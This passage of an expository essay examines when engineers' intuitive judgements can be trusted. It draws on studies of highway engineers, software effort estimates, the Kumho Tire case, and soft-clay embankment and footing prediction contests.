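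Some engineering work resembles the tasks in the review. The cost of a tunnel depends partly on how contractors, clients and politicians behave, and a company that has built two hundred similar tunnels could fit a formula to them. Formulas and machines also outperform people at the other extreme, where cues are so reliable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of automatic transport systems in airports. Similarly, a simple alarm is better than a tired operator at monitoring a pressure gauge overnight.

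### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Long experience can also make intuition worse. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. His predictions were always right because he was spreading the infection with his hands.

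Robin Hogarth called learning conditions "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" when it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they have learned. More experience helps if the two settings differ only by chance, but more of the same experience may not help at all if they differ systematically. For example, experience with heavy bridge decks did not prepare designers for the light deck at Tacoma Narrows.

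Engineers often work in wicked conditions because their safety margins hide errors of judgement. Suppose an engineer habitually overestimates the strength of clay by 20% and designs every embankment to a safety factor of 1.5. The real factor is 1.25 (1.5/1.2), so the banks will normally stand and each will look like a success. A standing bank shows that the clay was strong enough but not how much strength was left. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in shops. A manager who sells out knows that demand exceeded the stock but not by how much, and over time such managers underestimate demand, even after training and with money at stake.

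Preventive work also keeps engineers from learning whether their judgement was right. *Is teaching a wicked game*, an article on education, quotes Hogarth's comparison of a weather forecaster, whose forecast leaves the weather unchanged, with a physician, who acts on a diagnosis and so changes what happens to the patient. Similarly, when an engineer props up a suspect wall, nobody learns whether it would have fallen. An engineer who does this with every wall will therefore never find out that most of them were safe.

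Engineers can make these conditions kinder. They can load a test pile until it fails, put instruments in an embankment and compare the readings with a written prediction, or practise on simulations. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who watched simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another gave quite accurate answers to questions that people usually get wrong.

### One engineer, several levels of skill

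Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert in some parts of their work and not in others. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. How far to trust an expert's intuition therefore depends on the question as well as the person.

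An engineer's work fits this description. The ratings below apply the two conditions to six common tasks. They are inferred from how the work is done, and measured results could overturn them.

| Task | Validity of the cues | Repetition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault in a familiar machine | High: wear and looseness cause typical noise, heat and vibration | High: the same faults recur | Fast and fairly clear: the repair works or it doesn't |
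| Inspecting a site or structure | High for visible defects, low for hidden ones | High: many inspections a year | Mixed: testing settles some doubts, but missed defects may stay hidden for years |
| Estimating a project's cost | Medium: quantities and prices help, but later changes matter | Medium: many estimates, but the projects differ | Slow and unclear: the final cost reflects changes made since the estimate |
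| Predicting how far a building will settle | Medium: soil tests are informative, but the ground varies | Medium | Slow on clay, and missing if nobody measures |
| Judging the risk of a rare dam failure | Low to medium: muddy seepage is a real warning, but few signs lead to failure | Very low: most engineers never see a failure | Almost none |
| Designing the first of its kind | Unknown: familiar cues may not apply | None | Comes once, after the decision |

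A quick judgement deserves the most trust in the cases in the first row of the table, but even there the feedback can mislead. A mechanic who stops a noise by replacing three parts at once doesn't learn which part caused it. During a single site visit, an inspector's sense that a visible crack is unusual may be excellent, while their sense that nothing is wrong inside the concrete may be very unreliable.

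Thirty years without a dam failure is weak evidence that an engineer can recognise a safe dam. Suppose that one dam in 10,000 fails each year. An engineer who looks after 50 dams for 30 years then has an 86% chance of never seeing a failure. If those dams were ten times as likely to fail, the chance would still be 22%.

Engineers can also learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that most people learn which mushrooms are poisonous from others, rather than by eating them. Dam engineers can study failures all over the world, and pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. This helps with the lower rows of the table, but knowledge from case histories and calculations is usually written down somewhere, so it is reasonable to ask an engineer with a strong view about a dam to name the cases behind it. A mechanic who hears a failing bearing may have nothing to cite.

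Whether an expert's intuition can be trusted also depends on the exact question asked. A financial analyst can value a company quite well but can hardly ever predict how its share price will change. Similarly, an engineer who can say which of two slopes is more likely to slide may have no sound basis for saying that the worse one has a 1% chance of sliding next year.

### Do engineers know their limits?

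Fractionated expertise does less harm if experts know where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein suggest that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists do, and that they typically refuse to give opinions outside their field. A structural engineer, for example, knows when a question belongs to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. Kahneman and Klein think standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes keep people in these fields modest. They cite no study of engineers for this, and the claim seems to be based on the experts Klein had worked with.

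The reviews of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge design give mixed support to Kahneman and Klein's view that experts recognize the limits of their expertise. One reviewer admitted that he wasn't qualified to check the design, but three others endorsed it without checking the stresses. Moisseiff, the bridge's designer, made his mistake within his field, so refusing to judge matters outside it would not have prevented the error.

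One disaster can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show a gap in the argument. Engineers can easily see the boundary between structural and chemical engineering, because it has a name and there is someone else to call. It is harder to see where familiar settlement estimates end and unfamiliar ones begin, because that boundary has no name, there is no one else to call, and slow feedback does little to reveal it. The remark is probably true of referrals between specialities, but finding out whether engineers know how uncertain they are within their own speciality requires comparing their stated ranges with results.

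### A court examines an engineer's eye

American judges have faced the same problem when deciding which experts a jury may hear. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a minivan that overturned in July 1993 after a tyre blew out, killing one passenger and injuring others. The survivors and the dead passenger's representative sued the tyre's maker and distributor. Their case relied heavily on Dennis Carlson, a tyre analyst with a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin. He examined the tyre by eye and touch and concluded it had been defective.

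Carlson worked by elimination. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, which can happen when overloading or too little air makes a tyre overheat. He held that such abuse should leave at least two of four signs: more wear on the tread's shoulder than at its centre, a groove where the edge of the tyre presses against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the rim flange. If he found fewer than two, and no other, less common cause, he blamed a defect. This tyre was about five years old and bald in places, and had at least two badly repaired punctures. It also showed some trace of all four signs, but Carlson judged each trace too slight to count.

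The trial judge refused to let the jury hear the engineer. The judge applied four questions from *Daubert* (1993), a Supreme Court case about scientific evidence: has anyone tested the method, have other specialists reviewed it, how often is it wrong, and does the field accept it? An appeals court ruled that these questions were for science and did not apply to skill gained from experience. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a judge may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method "has produced erroneous results". Even a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff may have to show that others in the field would accept the tester's preparation.

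The justices accepted that qualified experts can often identify tyre abuse by eye and touch, but asked whether Carlson could do it for this tyre. The idea of fractionated expertise rests on the same distinction. Carlson relied on small differences in wear, but couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had reached his first conclusions from photographs and did not inspect the tyre until the morning he first gave sworn evidence. He also said that he would ideally look at many similar tyres to interpret an abnormal groove and that he had not done so, which means that by his own account he lacked the practice this judgement required.

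The tyre consultant's years at Michelin may have taught him less about crashes than they seem to. Engineers who examine tyres from a test rig can find out how much load and pressure each one had. After a crash, there is often no reliable record of how drivers treated the tyre, so a consultant may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Agreement among consultants wouldn't show that it was right either. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that general acceptance doesn't help show that an expert's testimony is reliable when the whole discipline is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

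Justice Stevens thought the appeals court should have reviewed the facts, but nobody disputed that judges may put such questions to engineers. Carlson's method was also easy to test. Someone could have run some tyres properly and others overloaded or underinflated, mixed them up, and counted how often he identified them correctly.

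## Do engineers judge better by intuition or by analysis?

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his team at the University of Colorado tested 21 highway engineers to compare each engineer's intuition with the same engineer's analysis. Most comparisons of people with formulas, including those that Grove and colleagues later combined, set a person against a formula that somebody else had prepared. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) objected that such formulas are always given the right data and almost never contain a mistake. Engineers who do their own analysis may leave out a variable, pick the wrong equation or make an arithmetic mistake.

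### Forty roads, judged nine ways

The engineers, all men aged between 30 and 70, gave about 20 hours each. They judged 40 stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado, one to three miles long, on three questions:

| Question | Yardstick | Method available to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| How beautiful is the road? | Ratings by 91 citizens | None |
| How safe is it? | Accidents per vehicle-mile over seven years | No formula, but broad agreement on which features matter |
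| How much traffic can it carry? | Vehicles per hour, worked out from the 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual* | The manual's formula |

Each engineer answered each question in three ways. He first watched film strips with about 100 frames per road and rated each road from 1 to 10. At least a week later he judged the same roads from bar graphs of eight to ten features, such as lane width and the steepest slope. After at least another week he got paper, pencils and a calculator, and wrote a formula to turn those features into an answer for any two-lane rural road. The engineers took about a minute per road with the film and 19 seconds with a bar graph. Most of the formula sessions averaged 51 minutes.

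The researchers scored each method by the correlation between the engineer's 40 answers and the yardstick, leaving out one road with an extreme accident rate when scoring safety. A correlation ignores the overall level, so an engineer who doubled every true accident rate would still score a perfect 1. The scores therefore measure how well engineers could tell dangerous roads from safer ones, but not whether they knew how dangerous the roads were.

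### The cognitive continuum

Hammond's cognitive continuum theory places all thinking on a line between intuition and analysis, rather than dividing it into two kinds, as is usual. In the middle is a mixture he called quasi-rationality, or common sense. Near the intuitive end, people think fast, are barely aware of how they reach an answer, and apply their own standards inconsistently. Near the analytical end, they think slowly and consistently. Intuitive judgements tend to be slightly wrong most of the time, while analytical ones are usually close to right but occasionally very wrong.

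Tasks have places on the line too. A task with many overlapping cues, which a person must take in by eye all at once, encourages intuition. A task with a few measured cues and a known formula encourages analysis. Hammond and colleagues scored their nine combinations on eight such features and added up the scores, so that a higher total means a more analytical task:

| | Film | Bar graphs | Formula |
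|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Safety | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Capacity | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

On this scale, writing a formula for beauty is a more intuitive task than judging safety from a film.

The theory predicts that the nearer a task is to the analytical end of the line, the more analytically an engineer will think. The researchers tested this by also scoring how analytically each engineer had worked, using signs such as his consistency and whether he trusted his method more than his answers. For 19 of the 21 engineers, this score tended to rise with the task's score, with an average correlation of about 0.5. The way the information was displayed influenced the engineers' thinking about as much as the question did. An engineer who gets photographs of a cracked bridge may therefore lean towards intuition even where a calculation is available.

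The theory also predicts that engineers will be most accurate when both the display and their way of thinking suit the question. Film should therefore work best for judging beauty, bar graphs for safety and formulas for capacity.

### Eye against formula

Formulas did tend to work best for capacity. For safety there was no clear pattern, and for beauty the prediction failed badly, since 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula. The researchers also counted how many engineers did better with the film or the bar graphs than with their own formula:

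| Question | Film or bar graphs beat the formula | The same, after correction for errors and inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11 of 20 engineers | 12 of 20 |
| Safety | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Beauty | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Formulas produced both the best and the worst scores. One engineer meant to subtract several factors from a maximum capacity but wrote an extra minus sign, and his answers had a correlation of −0.574 with the manual's. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to 0.879, which moved him from last place to first. Another engineer meant to give the less important safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so they dominated his formula and he scored 0.071.

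Of the roughly 60 formulas, 24 contained mistakes. For beauty, the faulty formulas gave almost the same answers as the corrected ones (a median correlation of 0.997), but the mistakes mattered much more for safety (0.715) and capacity (0.668). Peck's "sense of proportion" would have helped, since trying the capacity formula on one wide, flat road and one narrow mountain road would probably have exposed the minus sign within a minute.

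The beauty result has a simple explanation. None of the engineers had ever tried to calculate beauty, and with no theory to guide them, 15 of the 21 added up the features with some weights. This happened to suit the citizens' ratings, since a weighted sum of the eight features accounted for about 94% of the variation in them. The features also overlapped so much that almost any sensible weights would have worked, as with Dawes's equal weights. When judging by eye, the engineers probably combined the features in much the same way, but less consistently than a formula, which treats every road alike.

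### How far to trust the result

Hammond and colleagues write in their summary that intuition and quasi-rationality "frequently out-performed" analysis, but their tables support a weaker claim. They count the engineers who did better with film or bar graphs than with a formula, which gives each engineer two chances to beat the formula. If the three methods were equally good and luck decided their order, the better of film and bar graphs would beat the formula two times out of three, or for about 13 engineers out of 20 and 14 out of 21. The actual counts were lower, at 11 for capacity, 11 for safety and 3 for beauty, so they slightly favour the formula for capacity and safety and strongly favour it for beauty. A separate analysis by the researchers also found that accuracy tended to rise from film to bar graphs to formulas on all three questions.

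The corrected counts look better for intuition, but the correction repairs faulty formulas and also removes inconsistency, one of the main weaknesses of judging by eye. The corrected column therefore compares what the engineers knew rather than how well they judged.

The evidence that matching matters is also weak. Engineers did somewhat better when their way of thinking was closer to the task's place on the line (a correlation of about 0.35). But the researchers reported a correlation of −0.18 between accuracy and how well the display suited the question. By their coding, this means engineers did slightly worse when the two matched, yet they describe it as a slight benefit. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, this result counts against the theory.

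Every engineer worked with film first and formulas last. The researchers chose this order because earlier work suggested that analysis changes later intuitive judgements but not the reverse. By the time an engineer wrote a formula, though, he had already judged all 40 roads twice. Practice may have improved the formulas, or boredom may have made them worse, and the design can't separate these effects from the effect of analysis.

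The standards for beauty and capacity also favoured formulas. Citizens' ratings set the beauty standard, and 14 of the same citizens scored the features, such as colour and scenery, that went into the beauty formulas. Engineers watching the film had to rely on what they saw. The capacity standard was itself calculated by formula, without counting vehicles. One engineer recognised the manual's approach but said he couldn't remember the process or the numbers exactly. In a design office he would have opened the manual and probably beaten any judgement by eye.

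A later experiment seems to support matching more strongly. In *Coherence and Correspondence in Engineering Design Evaluations*, Evans, Katsikopoulos and Foster (2009) asked 49 MIT students to look at pairs of robots that classmates had built for a contest and predict which would win. Before each prediction, the students answered two questions. Some questions encouraged analysis, such as which robot had more parts, and others intuition, such as which was faster. Students predicted more accurately after the intuitive questions (p = 0.03), although half the instructors had expected the opposite.

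But speed probably matters more to winning than the number of parts, so the intuitive questions may simply have pointed students to better cues. Students did no calculations in either condition. Their judgements were compared with a ranking by experts because contest scores were too erratic (one robot scored 282 points in one round and 0 in the next), so a student could do well by sharing the experts' impressions.

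### The lens equation

Hammond explained such results using ideas from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond applied Brunswik's "lens model" to clinical judgement in 1955. In this model, people can't observe the thing they want to know, such as next year's accidents, so they infer it from imperfect cues, much as a lens gathers rays into an image.

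In 1964 psychologists turned the model into an equation. Its main part is the product of predictability, knowledge and consistency that gave the accuracy of the pump engineer's forecasts, and the full version adds a term for whatever the cues leave out:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

G stands for knowledge, Re for predictability and Rs for consistency. Researchers measure consistency by how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the person's judgements. C is the correlation between the errors the weighted sums make in predicting the outcomes and the errors they make in predicting the judgements. For an engineer judging road safety from the bar graphs, C is above zero if the engineer picks up something real that the sums miss, such as the extra danger of a sharp curve on a steep slope.

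Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.9, Rs is 0.7 and C is zero. The engineer knows almost exactly what matters, and the features predict accidents well, but inconsistency lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.57. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.81, while more study of road safety could raise G to at most 1 and accuracy to only 0.63. This engineer therefore has more to gain from a checklist or a spreadsheet, which can improve consistency, than from further training.

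The equation also explains the results for beauty. The engineers knew roughly what citizens liked, so G was high whichever method they used. Writing a formula raised their consistency to 1, which made their judgements more accurate. An engineer's formula for capacity was also perfectly consistent, but a misplaced minus sign made its estimates systematically wrong.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

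A formula that imitates an engineer removes the inconsistency without requiring the engineer to write anything. The formulas that imitated the 29 clinicians did the same. Goldberg (1970) also worked out when such a formula, called a model of the judge, should be more accurate than the judge, in *Man Versus Model of Man*.

In the equation, the model of the judge has an accuracy of G × Re, because it is perfectly consistent and has no residual term. The judge loses accuracy through inconsistency but may gain some through C. For the engineer with G and Re of 0.9 and Rs of 0.7, C would have to exceed 0.78 for the engineer to beat the model, which is hardly plausible. If Rs were 0.95, C would only have to exceed 0.30. Consistent engineers who notice things that aren't on the list can therefore do better than their own models.

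Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered data from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for models of the judges. The models' figure was calculated from an equation rather than by testing them on new cases, so it may overstate their accuracy.

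The models' advantage was larger when judges had little expertise, when they had no chance to learn the task, and when researchers handed them the cues ready-measured. The effect of expertise shows up in the averages. The residual term C was 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. Putting the averages for each group into the equation gives roughly:

| Judges | Accuracy of the judges | Accuracy of models of them |
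|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The experts' lower score doesn't mean they were worse, because this is only a rough calculation from averages and the two groups faced different tasks. The gap between judge and model is a more useful comparison, and for experts it is close to zero. Experts probably notice things that researchers didn't think to list.

Judges also seem to do better when they find the cues themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.62 when judges had to pick out the cues and 0.46 when researchers supplied the values. An engineer who walks the site may therefore have an advantage over one who works from a table of readings, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that judges improved most when someone told them how the cues related to the outcome. Telling them only the outcome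 of each case made no clear difference. Prompt feedback on outcomes alone may therefore not build intuition, at least over the hundred or so trials in a typical experiment.

A careful engineer can still have a low Rs. Suppose an engineer closes every bridge with a cracked main girder and weighs other features only when the girder is sound. A weighted sum reproduces this rule badly, so Rs is lower even though the engineer follows the rule perfectly. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond later admitted he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people combine information.

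Showing engineers the same case twice tests how consistent their judgements are. Hammond and colleagues did this with ten of the filmed roads, but the engineers recognised the roads, which made their judgements look more consistent than they were.

### Experts and models in software projects

Engineers who estimate how many hours a software project will take provide another test, because companies often record how long the work actually took. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies that compared experts with models. He counted an estimate as expert judgement if someone's intuition produced the final number, and as a model's if a mechanical procedure did. A typical model has the form

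effort = a × size^b × adjustment factor

where a and b are constants, size is a measure of how much the program must do, and the adjustment factor allows for things like the team's skill. Somebody usually has to judge the size and the skill, so such models still contain a good deal of judgement.

The experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and the models in six. This differs greatly from Grove's review, where people seldom beat the formulas. In the six field studies, which used real company projects, the experts were more accurate in three and the models in three, and none of the six reported a large difference.

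Experts could estimate more accurately than software tools and still be far off. In one study, 14 project leaders estimated a project that had taken 8 person-months. Their average estimate was 28.4 person-months, while two commercial tools gave 27.7 and 48.5. This counts as a win for the experts because the tools' average was further off, but the leaders' average and both tools' estimates were more than three times the actual effort.

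Jørgensen found that models did better when someone had fitted them to the company's own past projects. Some studies appear more than once in this table because they tested several models:

| Fit of the model to the company | Experts better | Models better | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no company data | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| General model with the company's productivity figures | 1 | 2 | 0 |
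| Model built only from the company's or similar projects | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a general model wrongly assumes that doubling a program's size has the same effect on the work everywhere. In a later summary for InfoQ, a software news site, Jørgensen gives this as a major reason why no estimation method consistently does best.

Experts did much better when they knew more than the model did. In studies where both had the same information, the experts' estimates were wrong by 157% on average. Where experts also had the client's written requirements, or knew who would do the work, the average error was 36%. One estimator inflates the first figure. He missed by an average of 1,107% on ten projects, probably because his experience was in military software and the projects were not. The best of the five estimators in that study had the most experience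 of similar projects, and he compared each new one with a project he remembered. He missed by 32%, while the study's better model missed by 107%.

The best estimator is hard to identify in advance. Among twenty experienced software professionals, accuracy on past tasks correlated at only 0.40 with accuracy on later ones. Models may be more useful as protection against wishful thinking. Two studies suggest that they help mainly on large projects, where experts tend to be most optimistic.

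Some of the experts' success may come from influence over the outcome rather than skill in predicting it. Once a manager has promised a project in 500 hours, the team may cut features or work harder to finish in 500 hours, and the estimate then looks accurate. People probably feel more committed to their own estimate than to a computer's. The highway engineers had no such influence over their roads, so their test is a better measure of predictive skill.

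A recent comparison also favours the human estimate. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) reanalysed 145 old projects for which someone had recorded an estimate at the start. They compared these estimates with three models that learned from part of the data and predicted the rest: a regression, a method that finds the three most similar projects, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. In all 100 random divisions of the data, the human estimate was the most accurate method on the data the models learned from. It was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.27, and averaging it equally with the three models raised this to about 1.58.

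The models were at a disadvantage because their only input for these projects was one measure of program size, while the people who made the estimates presumably knew much more. The result is also not entirely new evidence, because the projects come from a 2002 study that Jørgensen cites in his review.

Researchers have also tried language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 16 software projects, in which the models used each task's title and description to predict its story points, the scores a team gives tasks to show their relative size. People find it easier to say which of two tasks is bigger than to put a number on one, but comparing was no easier for the models. These tests measure agreement with the team rather than accuracy, because story points are themselves estimates. If a team always underestimates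 database work, a model that copies the team perfectly will underestimate it too.

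## How accurate are engineers' predictions, and do engineers know their own error?

Fourteen project leaders estimated an average of 28.4 person-months for a software job that had taken 8. That average doesn't show whether they knew how wrong they might be. A leader who gave a range of 5 to 60 person-months would have warned the client about the uncertainty, while one who gave a range of 25 to 32 would have misled the client about both the size of the job and how much anyone knew about it.

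Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and results. If a well-calibrated engineer predicts how far 20 buildings will settle, giving a range for each with a 90% chance of containing the answer, about 18 of the measured settlements will fall inside the ranges. An engineer whose ranges contain only 11 of the 20, or 55%, is overconfident. A small shortfall is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated engineer would still miss four or more out of 20 in about 13% of such tests.

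Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, when it rains 16 times, and 5% on the other 80, when it rains 4 times. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score reflects this difference by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.07, and lower scores are better.

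A fair test also needs predictions made before the event, because engineers who know the outcome can adjust their assumptions until the calculation fits. In 1973 T. William Lambe, a soil engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called these Class A predictions and those made after the event Class C. In *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, Van and Barends reviewed a set of conference papers on monitored structures and found that almost all of them presented hindcasts, meaning calculations of something that had already happened. The papers' authors were satisfied if a hindcast came within 10% to 50% of the measurements.

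*Predicted and measured behaviour of a test embankment on Ballina clay* describes one team's predictions from before and after the results were released. The team first treated the clay as one uniform layer and predicted the settlement well, but not the water pressure or the sideways movement. After seeing the results, the team split the clay into two layers and matched all three better. The second model may be better, but testing that would require a new embankment.

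### The embankment north of Boston

In 1968 highway builders left an embankment about 12 m (40 ft) high on about 37 m of soft clay north of Boston. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, MIT and the state's public works department planned to load one stretch to complete failure in the summer of 1974 to assess methods of predicting stability. The organisers asked seven recognised experts how much more fill would make it fail. The experts had geological data, test drilling results, and measurements taken during the original construction.

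The bank failed after 5.7 m (18.7 ft) of extra fill. Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, reports that the experts' best estimates averaged 4.8 m (15.6 ft), which is 17% too low but on the safe side. He considers this good because failure depends on the bank's total height, and the average estimate of that was only about 5% low. But the experts already knew that the first 12 m would stand, so 17% is the fairer figure.

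Each expert also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Three or four of the seven ranges should have contained it, but none did. If the experts were well calibrated and their judgements independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 tries. But they were judging the same clay from the same data, so the same oddity could have misled them all. This makes the result weaker evidence than seven misses on seven different embankments.

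The experts also gave minimum and maximum values, and only three of these ranges contained the answer. Many were only as wide as the same expert's 50% range, or narrower, which makes no sense if "minimum" and "maximum" have their ordinary meaning. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke, who published the results in 1976, concluded that the two terms are "essentially meaningless unless related to relative likelihood or probability".

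Twenty-six audience members also made estimates, with much less time, and 16 of their 50% ranges contained the answer. Christian doesn't know why they did better, but people with less reputation at stake may have been more willing to give a wide range.

Later accounts disagree about whether the experts gave 50% or 95% ranges. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, call them 95% ranges, as does a slide by Baecher in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021). If so, the experts did far worse, since a 95% range should almost never miss the true value. The evidence for 50% is stronger. Christian took his figure from Hynes and Vanmarcke's paper, and a summary table by Winkler and colleagues contradicts their own text and agrees with him. It lists no answers inside the 50% ranges and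 57%, or four of the seven experts, outside the extreme ones.

### Ballina: an embankment

Engineers have run larger tests near Ballina, in New South Wales, where a new motorway crossed deep soft clay. Embankments with up to 14 m of fill sank by as much as 6.4 m in three years. Kelly, in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*, says that many settlement predictions made during design were inaccurate. The builders recovered with the observational method, but this cost money. The Centre for Geotechnical Science and Engineering, an Australian research group, reports similar problems along the Pacific Highway despite many years of experience with it.

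The researchers built a trial embankment in 2013, 3 m high and 80 m long, with vertical drains to help water escape from the clay. At a symposium in September 2016, they compared three years of measurements with 28 predictions by academics and practising engineers. Pineda, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *The Ballina soft soil Field Testing Facility*, call these Class A predictions, a term that strictly means predictions made before the event. The predictors had not seen the measurements, but the embankment had already been sinking for three years.

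Most contestants predicted too little settlement. Their predictions for three years apparently ranged from 0.45 m to 1.40 m. They also predicted that the bank would sink faster than it did at first, and more slowly than it did after the first year. Clay sinks under a load as water squeezes out of it, so the speed depends on its permeability, or how easily water passes through it. Contestants overestimated this permeability about tenfold.

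Pineda and colleagues attribute much of the spread to the choice of soil properties. Some practitioners relied on experience and rules of thumb for the key values, although the site had unusually good test data. A rule of thumb can be more accurate than a site's own readings when there are only three of them, but it loses that advantage when there are many.

A settlement prediction can also be accurate because two errors cancel. Pushing an ordinary thin-walled tube into soft clay disturbs the sample inside it. In the laboratory, the disturbed clay starts to give way under a smaller load than it would in the ground, which raises the predicted settlement. Under larger loads it compresses less than undisturbed clay would, which lowers the prediction. An engineer with poor samples may therefore get the right answer and learn to trust a method that fails at sites where the errors don't cancel.

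### Ballina: a footing

The other Ballina contest had a simpler task. Researchers cast two nearly identical concrete footings, 1.8 m square, at the bottom of shallow pits. A month later they loaded them to failure with concrete blocks in about an hour. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) reports 50 predictions from 88 engineers in 13 countries. Practitioners sent 23 of them, academics 16 and undergraduates 11.

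| Quantity | Measured | Lowest prediction | Median prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load at failure | 205 kN | 130 kN | about 330 kN | 2,240 kN |
| Settlement at a quarter of that load | 3 mm | 0.1 mm | 8.5 mm | 877 mm |
| Settlement at half of that load | 6 mm | 0.1 mm | 25 mm | over 1,200 mm |
| Settlement at the full load | 22 mm | 0.8 mm | 125 mm | over 2,200 mm |

Only five of the 50 contestants came within 20% of the failure load, and 82% overestimated it. The settlement predictions look worse than they are, partly because contestants who overestimated the strength calculated settlements for a heavier load than the footing ever carried. Also, a prediction of 9 mm instead of 3 mm is three times too high but would seldom matter to a building. At a quarter of the load, about 65% of the contestants predicted the settlement to within 10 mm.

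The errors in strength matter more, because they were on the dangerous side. If each contestant had designed a footing to carry half the load they predicted it could bear, a safety factor of 2, 17 of the 50 footings would have failed. With a safety factor of 3, three would have failed. Engineers usually design with a cautious value for the clay's strength rather than a best guess, so real designs should do better, but the calculation shows how much of a safety factor an ordinary error of judgement can use up.

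At Boston the experts' average was better than their individual ranges suggested, and one of Baecher's lessons is that a group often forecasts better than any of its members. For the Ballina footing, however, the average prediction was 404 kN, nearly double the true value, and 33 of the 50 contestants came closer. Averaging cancels errors only when some people guess too high and others too low.

The method didn't predict who would do well. The most accurate contestant and the least accurate used the same short formula, a relative of the one-line rule for embankments:

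failure load = area × (6 × strength of the clay + a term for soil pressing down beside the footing)

The most accurate contestant assumed a strength of 10 kPa and left out the last term because a gap separated the footing from the walls of its pit. This gave 3.24 × 60, or 194 kN, which the contestant rounded up to 200. Including the last term, with 1.5 m of soil at 16 kN/m³, would have added about 78 kN. Reaching the worst prediction with the factor of 6 and no last term would take a strength of about 115 kPa, more than eleven times as high. Doherty and colleagues couldn't tell what the contestant who made that prediction had assumed. Detailed computer models did no better as a group. They produced some of the accurate answers, but also four of the 17 that were more than double the true value.

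Accuracy was also not strongly related to whether a practitioner, an academic or a student had made the prediction. This casts some doubt on the value of experience, although the contest compared groups of people and did not measure years spent designing footings on soft clay. It also could not test how well contestants knew their own error, because they gave single figures without ranges.

Doherty and colleagues argue that the site data weren't to blame. They fed strengths from six kinds of test into a simple computer model and got failure loads between 26% too low and 33% too high, with four of the six within about 7%. Their point is fair, but this was a Class C calculation. Unlike the contestants, they knew the failure load was 205 kN when they chose which features to model.

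### Agreement is not accuracy

Doherty and colleagues trace the spread in predictions to the step where an engineer turns test results into properties for a calculation, and they would like software to derive those properties directly from the data. Engineers using the same software would certainly agree more, but a European reactor safety exercise that Winkler and colleagues describe is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

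In the 1980s eight teams estimated how likely one safety system in a French type of 1,300-megawatt reactor was to fail. The system supplies water to carry away heat when the normal supply stops. Each team drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and then put failure rates into it. The organisers compared the highest estimate with the lowest at four stages:

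| What the teams shared | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| A comparison of their qualitative analyses | 36 |
| The same fault tree, with different data | 9 |
| The same fault tree and the same data | Nearly 1 |

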